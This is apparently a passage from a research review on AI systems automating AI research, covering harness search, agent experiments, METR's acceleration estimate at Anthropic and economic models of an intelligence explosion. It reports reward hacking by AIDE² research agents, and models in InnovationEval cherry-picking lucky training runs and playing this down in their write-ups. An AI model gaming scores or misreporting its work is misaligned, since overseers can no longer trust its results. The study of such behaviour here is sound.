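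Overfitting may not explain all of the difference. ELITE never used results from SWE-bench Pro, yet with the same model it also gained much more on that test than on the other two. The basic harness may have been especially bad at SWE-bench Pro. ELITE's gains of 9 and 5 points on the other two tests are therefore a more cautious estimate of the gain from a general improvement.

Developers can reduce overfitting by restricting which changes they keep. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of research on recursive self-improvement, describes RRSI, a method that limits the size of each edit and rejects changes that seem to exploit a particular benchmark. RRSI scored up to 4.3 points higher on tests not used in the search than the same kind of search without these limits, and it used about 30 per cent fewer tokens.

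### The same budget without a new harness

An evolved harness can also do better simply because it uses more computation. For example, one of ELITE's changes has the model review its work after finishing a task. Ren and colleagues did not compare their final harness with the original at equal computation per task, so part of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

Wang and colleagues made this kind of comparison with a different method, where a model revises the harness after studying earlier attempts. Each approach was limited to five rounds or tries per task. The scores are averages across three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The last column counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

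| Use of the budget | Without the benchmark's tests | With the benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|
| One try, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate tries | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeated revision of the answer | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness revised for all tasks together | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness revised for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

The harness revised for all tasks together did worse than the original harness with either separate tries or repeated revision. With the tests available, a single try with the revised harness scored 69.7 per cent, only 2 points above the original, so most of its apparent gain came from having five tries. It also generalised poorly to tasks outside the search.

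This comparison leaves out the lower running cost of a good harness. Five tries cost five times as much as one on every future task, while a developer pays for a harness search once and can keep using the result. With enough tasks, a gain of 2 points at no extra running cost could be worth the price of the search. But the search used the same tasks as the final test, so the true gain may be smaller than 2 points.

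Harness changes did much better on long games. On ARC-AGI-3, revising the harness for each task scored 80 per cent higher than keeping the harness fixed and repeatedly revising the attempts, with the same budget. On another set of games, the advantage was 11 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that games suit this approach because they are hard and unfamiliar, and give detailed feedback during play. Harness search therefore seems most useful where the existing harness fits the task badly, as was also the case for ELITE's basic agent.

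### Does the next model make the harness unnecessary?

Training now provides some gains that once came from a harness. In 2022, users had to prompt a model to reason step by step, but reasoning models now do so unprompted. Power sampling and reinforcement learning also overlap, since both raise the probability of answers that the original weights already favoured. In an August 2025 essay listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain expected the same to happen to teams of agents. Many of these teams relied on elaborate prompts, and Ho and Denain thought developers would instead train models to work together.

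Instructions about how to work are the easiest part of a harness to replace with training, because a model can learn the same habits. Training can't make up for information the harness hides, such as whether a command failed. The gains with Claude Opus 5.5 show that a strong model can still benefit from harness changes, and Ren and colleagues found that a harness developed with DeepSeek's model also helped Qwen's. Neither result shows how much of the benefit would remain with a later version of the same model. Measuring that would require testing the old and new weights in both the original and the improved harness.

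A developer can also use the output of a harness to train the next model. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which models wrote programming puzzles and attempted solutions, a program ran the solutions, and the models trained on the solutions that worked. This took about 0.04 per cent of the original training compute and improved the smallest model more than switching to a model trained with 22 times as much compute, although the comparison models had no special training in programming.

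## How large are the gains when AI systems write the code?

AI systems usually improve code by trial and error. A language model proposes an edit, another program runs the edited code and scores the result, and the system keeps the edit if the score went up. Otherwise it restores the previous version and the model tries another edit. Karpathy's autoresearch, from 2026, is about as simple as such a loop can be. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach as editing one piece of code repeatedly and keeping each edit that improves a test score. Other systems keep several versions in case the best one can't be improved further, or run many agents that read each other's results. ASI-Arch used a loop of this kind to search for architectures.

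As with the code that runs a finished network, the size of the gain depends as much on the starting code as on the AI. The same AI could make an untuned program 50 times as fast, but one that already holds a speed record only 1 per cent faster.

### One kernel in a long training run

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, combines the loop with evolutionary search. Language models rewrite programs from a growing collection, and automatic tests determine which ones to build on. Google applied it to a kernel (a small program that a chip runs over and over) that multiplies matrices during the training of its Gemini models. The kernel became about 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1 per cent.

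Amdahl's law connects the two numbers. If one part of a program takes a share *p* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole program takes

(1 − p) + p/s

times as long as before. With *s* = 1.23, the kernel needs about 19 per cent less time, since 1/1.23 is about 0.81. The whole run became 1 per cent shorter, so the kernel must have taken about 0.01/0.19, or 5 per cent, of the training time. Even a kernel that took no time at all would have saved only that 5 per cent.

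An AI therefore has to improve most parts of a training run to make the whole run much faster. Small savings can still be worthwhile, because one per cent of a $100 million run is $1 million, enough to pay for many failed edits.

### Known techniques in new combinations

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave groups of AI agents three public training programs to improve. Each agent had a speciality, such as architecture, data or the optimiser, and could read a shared log of what the others had tried. People set up the experiments but didn't choose or repair any of the 1,197 edits.

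| Task | Starting point | Result | Edits tried | Edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss for a 16-megabyte language model trained for 10 minutes | 1.0810 bits per byte, a public record | 1.0722 (0.8% lower) | 900 | 36 |
| Highest test score for a 12-layer *nanochat* model in a fixed time | 0.162, the unmodified recipe | 0.224 (39% higher) | 200 | 5 |
| Shortest time to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy | 26.4 seconds, a published speed recipe | 25.1 seconds (4.6% shorter) | 97 | 4 |

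The first task shows that there may be little left to gain once people have competed to improve a program. Human entrants had already cut the loss by 12 per cent from OpenAI's simple reference version, and the agents cut it by another 0.8 per cent.

The 39 per cent gain on *nanochat* began with an ordinary fix. One agent noticed that the attention step was using a slow routine and switched it to a fast one. Later edits used the time saved to train on more text, which raised the score. The gain would have been smaller if the program had already used the fast routine.

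Fewer than 4 per cent of the edits improved a score. About half of the others ran properly but did no better, and the rest crashed, took too long or broke a rule. Returns fell quickly in the first task, where 200 edits produced about 90 per cent of the improvement from 900. The shared log seems to have helped a good deal. Agents that couldn't read it achieved less than half as much in 200 edits, though Ning and colleagues ran each version only once. They conclude that the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing "as structurally novel as the original Transformer".

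An AI can still make large gains with known techniques. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked four Claude Opus 5.5 agents to do all the post-training for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model that had been trained only to predict text. The agents had 32 graphics chips, public data and starter code for the standard methods. They got no research advice from people and could not consult a stronger model.

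After 104 hours and about $12,000, the model's average score on six tests had risen from 15.9 to 67.3. Alibaba's own post-trained version scored 66.5. On a second set of tests, which the agents weren't told about, their model scored 48.2 and Alibaba's 47.9.

This is a much stronger baseline than untuned code, but the comparison somewhat favors the agents. Alibaba's version dates from July 2025, so the agents could use data and methods published later. Much of the public data also came from stronger models, so the small model still learned from them indirectly. And the agents could focus on the six abilities tested, while Alibaba presumably had other uses in mind too.

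The agents reached this level by chaining fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, distillation from their own earlier models, and weight averaging across several models. All four settled on the same collection of reasoning examples within the first hour and tested few alternatives. They caught problems with the length and format of their data but rarely checked whether the answers were correct.

### Fifty-two times as fast as what?

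The largest gain in this area comes from a test that Anthropic gives its new models. Each model gets the same program for training a small AI model and has to make it run faster while passing the same correctness checks. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× by April 2026. According to *AI R&D Automation*, a person takes four to eight hours to reach 4×, but this doesn't show how far an expert could get in a month.

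Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement, and that it should not be read as a real-world training speed-up. For example, if the new program does the same arithmetic on the same processor, it can be 52× faster only if the old one ran at less than 2 per cent of the processor's peak speed. *nanochat* already runs at about 35 per cent of peak, so its speed could increase less than threefold in this way.

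The rise from 3× to 52× is more informative than the 52× alone. The starting code stayed the same, so the models must have become much better at this kind of work in less than a year. Anthropic did not conclude that they could replace its engineers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, from June, places that model well below the company's engineers in AI research and development, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September, does the same for the newer model.

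### Rewriting the research agent

An AI can also work on the agent that does the research. Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI built AIDE², a system with one loop inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a task, such as training a model to reach a high score, and edits the code until it has spent a fixed sum of money. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's own code and runs the new version on the whole set of tasks. The new version replaces the old one only if it scores better on data that the inner agent never sees. Every version has the same budget, so a higher score can't come from spending more.

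The inner agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the outer one on Claude Opus 4.7, both well behind current models. In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The inner agent's score rose 11 per cent, from 0.703 to 0.778, but it had started as a stripped-down version of an older agent. Weco's own product, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks, so the final agent beat it by 4 per cent.

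Seven accepted rewrites are weak evidence by themselves. If 100 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, later versions would still beat the previous best score about four times on average. Two further runs produced only two and four accepted rewrites.

The tests on other tasks are more convincing. Srikanth and colleagues tried the agents on four benchmarks that weren't used in the selection, and the final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four. One involved speeding up progress on a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem absent from the selection tasks. An agent from the middle of the run did better than the final one on two of the four, so the later rewrites didn't help everywhere.

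Many of the changes were sensible engineering. The original agent put its full history into every prompt, while the final agent used short summaries, which made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter and left more money for further attempts. The original also kept refining whichever solution had the best score. The final agent switched between five strategies, and every five steps it continued from the best solution so far with a different strategy. One new rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the runs, they found that the rule had never changed a choice.

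The rewritten agents also did less reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents write faster kernels, then put these kernels into complete training programs to see whether the speed-up survived. The first agent hacked the reward in 21 of 38 cases (55 per cent) and the last in 12 (32 per cent), compared with 15 (39 per cent) for the human-built agent. The last agent's lead over the human-built one is therefore only three cases. Reward hacking fell even though the selection never rewarded a reduction, and nobody knows which of the rewrites caused the fall.

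In the main run, the human-built agent did all the rewriting, and the improved agent never worked on its own code. Srikanth and colleagues then put an improved agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built one, in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final scores were 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The improved agent got close to its final score in about half as many steps, but the runs varied too much to show that it was faster. AIDE² had produced a better research agent, but there was no clear evidence that this agent was better at improving an agent's code.

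### Progress at a whole company

Each of these experiments covers one kind of program, while an AI company works on every part of the system at once. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

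The public part relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 until then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these results:

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
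| Main estimate from the index | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, with 1.3× or 3× also plausible |

Anthropic's models improved about as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier rate. The lower figure of 1.4× might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the growth since then, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

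Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7× to 1.9×. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15× to 1.3× this year.

Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. In August, the company said in a public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report.

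The cause is less certain than the speed-up. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, and that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Hiring is an obvious candidate. Zinner reports that one employee told METR it was probably the main reason for the faster progress. Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, so the estimate rests largely on METR's judgement.

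The index also rises when a company trains larger models, buys better data or trains for the skills that benchmarks test, so it doesn't measure the gains from code alone. Most of the tasks it is based on have clear answers, so the doubling may not apply to messier work.

### Research without people

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an AI can complete a research project by itself. The AI had to invent a post-training method as good as SDPO, which comes from a recent paper by human researchers and teaches a model using its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access.

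On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. It also made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for that. Even this small gain seems to have come from existing methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest ones. Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. People therefore had to check every result, which uses up some of the time the AI saves.

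Newer models did not solve the task either, even though GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper's results, which suggests that making the idea work was difficult too, not just coming up with it.

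InnovationEval has covered only one paper so far, and that paper reports a success. Many human projects fail, so the 15 per cent figure doesn't measure how the AI compares with an average researcher given the same chips and brief. A separate study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the work. The accompanying post is titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

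The Athanor agents used about 3,300 hours of chip time, close to what each model had in InnovationEval, and matched a company's product by combining published methods and public data. The task in InnovationEval was to find a new method, so combining published ones wasn't enough. The two experiments used different models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much harder invention is than combining known methods, but the result is consistent with what Ning and colleagues saw in their 1,197 edits.

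### How AI can double the pace without doing the research alone

Amdahl's law applies to research projects as well as to programs. If AI does nine tenths of the work in a typical project almost instantly, researchers finish projects ten times as fast. The AI still can't finish a project alone, because it can't do the last tenth. A test of full automation would therefore give a score near zero until shortly before AI could do whole projects, even though it had been speeding up researchers for years.

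Interviews at Anthropic are consistent with this. One researcher said that people used to leave some ideas untested because each would take a day or two to program, and that trying them now takes almost no effort. People still decide which ideas are worth a large experiment and notice when a result is wrong.

The amount of code gives a rough idea of the gain. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If code and all other work count equally towards research output, and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8 (about 2.8) times as productive. Across the whole company, merged code changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September, though many of those changes may be small.

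Doubling the pace of overall progress would require a larger gain than this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Suppose training compute and software efficiency each used to grow fourfold a year, so that their product, effective compute, grew 16-fold. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 256-fold (16²) in a year. If training compute still grows only fourfold, software efficiency must grow 64-fold (4³), which is three times its previous pace. Cotra allows for a range of about two to three times.

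Researchers also need chips for their experiments, and AI doesn't give them more of those. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress grows with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easiest ideas have been found, and notes that Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12×. These reports are weak evidence, because people can't easily tell how long the work would have taken without AI.

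The calculation is sensitive to labour's assumed share of progress. If that share were 70 per cent instead of half, tripling the pace would take about 4.8 times as much labour instead of nine. The 64-fold figure is more than three times the highest central estimate in Ho's survey of past progress, so part of the rise in Anthropic's index may have come from something other than effective compute, such as training on skills close to the benchmarks.

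AI may also help researchers get more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight research problems and 24 human experts. The AI chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same one for every model tested, wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It matched the best human attempts with less than half the compute, a gain of 2.3× (95 per cent interval 1.15× to 4.37×), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. Provided that someone has already picked a problem worth solving, an AI could get as much out of a fixed stock of chips on problems like these as experts would get out of twice as many.

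## Are the gains enough for self-improvement to feed on itself?

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that outdoes every person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so it could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

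Self-improvement feeds on itself only if each gain speeds up research by a larger factor than the research needed for the next gain grows. Suppose a better machine makes research twice as fast, but the next improvement of the same size takes four times as much research. That improvement then takes twice as long as the last one, so progress slows down even though machines do all the work.

### The threshold

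Economists express this with a single number, the returns to software research, *r*. If R is all the research done so far and S is the efficiency of AI software, then

S = Rʳ

Doubling cumulative research multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. To double S, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. With twice as many researchers on the job, the time it takes changes by a factor of

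2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.4 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years |

Ten doublings are a gain of about 1,000×. If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, which produces a software intelligence explosion, where AI progress accelerates through better software alone. In 2025, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argued that the feedback could be strong enough for this. The 2023 sceptic's point about sublinear returns doesn't rule it out, because the loop can run on more AI researchers of the same quality, as long as twice as many get twice as much done.

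The gains may not be enough. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a more general factor, 2^(p(1/r − 1)), for how long each doubling takes relative to the one before. Here *p* is less than 1 if parallel researchers duplicate each other's work, or if extra thinking can't fully replace extra experiments. When *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last, instead of 21 per cent less. Doublings still get faster only if *r* is above 1, but the same two problems also lower *r*.

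### How researchers estimate *r*

When research and efficiency both grow at steady rates, *r* is the ratio of the two rates on a logarithmic scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI software becomes about 2.51 times as efficient each year, while the staff of the leading companies grows about 2.36-fold. That gives

r = ln 2.51 / ln 2.36 ≈ 1.07

The paper compares this with earlier estimates. Ege Erdil and others based theirs on the history of chess programs, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on language models and computer vision, and Davidson and Houlden mainly on computer vision.

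| Estimate | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and others, chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central values are a little above 1, but every range except the last includes values both above and below 1. Estimates of *r* depend on how fast efficiency grew in the past, which is disputed. With the same staff growth, *r* would be about 2.7 if efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and about 0.3 if it grew by 30 per cent a year, Byrnes's figure for the core learning method. In the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the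 uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion happens, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

Research effort is hard to measure too, since staff are only one part of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also counts the chips that run experiments and the chips that run AI researchers, and weights each input by what companies spend on it. It assumes that the total triples each year, because data is lacking. Efficiency also triples, which gives an *r* of 1. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than efficiency, *r* is lower than these estimates suggest.

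### Is the loop strong enough today?

The formula assumes that AI does all the research, but people still do part of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore adds a second condition, which is that AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Otherwise, those tasks limit the pace of research, however efficient the automated ones become.

The paper estimates this from METR's time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. If research work is spread over short and long tasks like METR's test tasks, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. That gives a central value of 3.45 for the second condition, which also has a threshold of 1. Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80 per cent of the simulations, and both conditions hold in 49 per cent.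 The paper notes that the 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead estimates how strong the loop has been so far, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure ability. It calculates that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still unclear. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out at 9 per cent per point. That figure is probably too high for research as a whole, because engineering is only part of it.

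An increase of 15 per cent per point would have compounded to about 9× over those 16 points. Anthropic's staff have more recently reported speed-ups of about 12× with newer models, which score higher on the index, so the loop may now be closer to the threshold. METR found that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't show whether the loop is self-sustaining, because Anthropic was also adding staff and chips, and a self-sustaining loop has to accelerate without such additions.

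### More researchers on the same chips

A thousand AI researchers can't test a thousand ideas at once if their company has chips for only fifty experiments. By one estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, experiments already took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs took the rest.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. The table assumes that labour and experiments matter equally at first, and that labour then grows while the compute for experiments stays fixed.

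| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 100× the labour | With 10,000× the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30× | 2,550× |
| 1 | 10× | 100× |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98× | 2.00× |

In the last case, AI labour can at most double the pace of research, however much of it there is. Once research reaches that pace, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the one before (about 1.8 times when *r* is 1.2), so progress slows and the explosion ends.

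Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labour were substitutes in their first model but complements in their second, which accounts for the size of the leading AI models. So we can't yet tell from these data which row of the table applies. The second model deserves some weight because many ideas fail at full size. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted by Epoch AI).

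The usual answer is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, as past improvements did, so a fixed stock of chips can run more useful experiments. But if an idea needs a test at full size, and full size means as many FLOPs as the company can afford, the number of such tests stays the same however efficient the software becomes. AI can still choose its experiments more carefully, as the best model in Sherburn's test did when it matched human experts with less than half their compute. This is a one-time gain unless the AI's judgement keeps improving.

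Most published forecasts assume that this problem is moderate or leave it out. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity at 1, and the 49 per cent figure comes from a model that doesn't include experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a company could measure the elasticity by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

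### How much progress came from larger training runs?

All the estimates of *r* divide past progress by research effort, which treats all of the progress as the result of research. But Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that most of the measured gain came from a few ideas that became more valuable as training runs grew. If so, some of the progress was due to more computing power. In an explosion driven by software alone, training runs would stop growing, and that part of the progress would stop too. In a post for Epoch AI, Ho argues that existing models of the explosion all overlook this.

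Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that this correction could be decisive. If software progress would be only half as fast with training compute held constant, *r* would halve. All five central estimates in the earlier table would then fall below 1, although four of the ranges would still extend above 1. But the correction may be smaller. In Davidson's made-up example, a company's gain shrinks from 3.3× to 2.5× when it tests its new methods at the previous year's budget, which would lower *r* by about a quarter.

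Ho also points out that some estimates of *r* err in the other direction by assuming that efficiency triples each year. Using Ho's guess of 10× instead would roughly double them. Combined with the correction that halves *r*, this would leave it roughly unchanged.

The loop might also work without larger training runs. Models improved a good deal in the year before Ho's post, although training compute hardly grew, and Ho thinks better data is the likelier explanation. AI researchers might also find methods that work well without more compute. Ho suspects that such methods are rare, since people would otherwise have found them already. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that people might not have looked, because companies whose compute grows several-fold every year have an incentive to develop methods that work best at large scale, and may have neglected those that suit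 a fixed budget.

Ho now considers an explosion less likely, but still possible. Ho estimates about a 15 per cent chance that software will become 100,000 times as efficient within a year of AI taking over the research.

### Will the data run out?

Self-improvement can rely on better data instead of larger training runs only if there is a steady supply of that data. A shortage of raw text matters less than it might seem. Forethought points out that software progress means reaching the same ability with less compute and less data, and that researchers can use the same text in every experiment.

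Improving the quality of training data is harder, because filtered web pages, experts' answers and practice tasks copied from existing software all draw on what people already know or have made. Once AI surpasses the experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about a problem at length and then training on the result. This is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but it takes more computation than copying an expert.

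A related problem is that language models learn poorly from a single paper. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written huge numbers of tutorials, discussions and programs about it, but no such material exists when an AI invents a replacement. An AI that matched human researchers on familiar methods could therefore fall behind them on its own inventions until it had written the training material or become better at learning from a few examples.

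Forethought expects both problems to slow an explosion without stopping it, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. At an *r* of 1.5, doublings that would have taken 12, 9.5 and 7.6 months might take 18, 14.3 and 11.3 months, so progress would still accelerate. This argument depends on the proportion staying constant. At an *r* of 1.2, each doubling is only 11 per cent shorter than the last, so the acceleration would disappear if the problems lengthened each successive doubling by a further 12 per cent or so. That could happen if good examples become steadily harder to make as AI gets further beyond human ability.

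Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time an explosion takes. It thinks data is more likely to delay the start, because companies may need examples of every part of a researcher's job before AI can do all of it.

### Friction

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that self-improvement is real but will lose too much efficiency to become explosive. An explosion requires that models keep producing better models, that each generation brings a larger improvement than the last, and that the process stays efficient. Lambert doubts that these conditions will hold and expects that progress will, in hindsight, look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. As a company adds agents and chips, more of their work repeats what others have done.

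Lambert's argument relies partly on what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake, the idea that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. As evidence, Lambert quotes a finding that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. But estimates of *r* already include this effect, since ideas were getting harder to find throughout the years they cover. The effect would change the result only if it grew faster than it has so far.

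Lambert's other point, which is more specific to AI, is that current agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's loss, while the best human researchers get many ideas to work together. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training is in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially when the model mustn't get worse at other things. Historical estimates of *r* are weak evidence about whether agents can combine ideas this way, because people did that work in the past.

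The experiments with AI agents give mixed evidence. The Athanor agents combined several methods well enough to match Alibaba's own post-training, but AIDE²'s improved research agent was not clearly better at improving other agents. Both experiments were much simpler than a leading company's training run.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a "growth spurt" that could occur if AI can improve only the parts of AI development that are easy to test. Progress accelerates at first, but by Amdahl's law the parts that stay the same soon limit the total gain. According to the paper, AI will probably help most with work that is easy to check, such as writing faster code for running a network, and least with designing new architectures.

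Six months later, in *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic now have thousands of agents doing fairly productive work, but still takes a self-described moderate view of where this leads.

### How much room is left?

Even with *r* well above 1, a loop has to end when the software nears its limit. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away that limit is. They start from an AI that can replace every researcher at an AI company and assume it took 10²⁸ FLOPs to train. They think its training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, which would make a human education equivalent to roughly 10²⁴ FLOPs. Possible gains beyond the human level, from better data and better learning algorithms, bring their estimate of the total improvement to between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times. They describe much of this as guesswork.

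The acceleration would end long before the software reached such a limit. In Davidson and Houlden's model, *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. With a limit ten orders of magnitude away, this happens after five or six doublings, a gain of about 50×. Efficiency keeps rising after that, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If *r* started at 3, the acceleration would last for two thirds of the doublings and bring a gain of more than a million×. Davidson and Houlden say that their assumption about how *r* falls could be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

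### What human learning proves

People are the best evidence that there is this much room for improvement. Someone who heard or read 50,000 words a day would take in about 365 million words by the age of 20. Llama 3 8B trained on about 16 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as many, and is far worse than most adults at learning a new job. People also learn from sight and touch, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is so large that much better ways of learning from text must be possible.

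It is less clear that anyone can reach these gains by editing today's code. A learning method is code, so in principle some edit would produce a better one. But a programmer can know that a better method exists without knowing what to change.

One doubt is that evolution may have done much of the learning in advance, so that a child starts with far more than a network with random weights. Forethought answers that evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, yet the same brain can learn string theory, so the brain's advantage can't be mostly inherited knowledge about particular tasks. That is a good reply about knowledge, but it leaves open how complicated the learning method is and how long it would take to find.

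Forethought also finds it unclear how much better language models have become at learning from little data. Training them may now take thousands of times less compute because of changes that brought them hardly any closer to human learning. In that case, we can't use past rates of progress to predict when they will learn as efficiently as humans. Forethought sees several possible routes to that goal, including better training algorithms, artificial data and new approaches. The most developed is learning from the prompt, where models already pick up new tasks from a few examples without changing their weights.

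Byrnes expects the large jump to come from a different kind of AI. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes leans towards the view that people working on a given technique soon get close to the best it can do with the available data and hardware, so only a new paradigm brings a large gain. The alternative view is that thousands of person-years of work turn up many improvements that together raise efficiency by several orders of magnitude. Byrnes takes the modest gains in language models since the transformer as some support for the first view, but admits that one case proves little.

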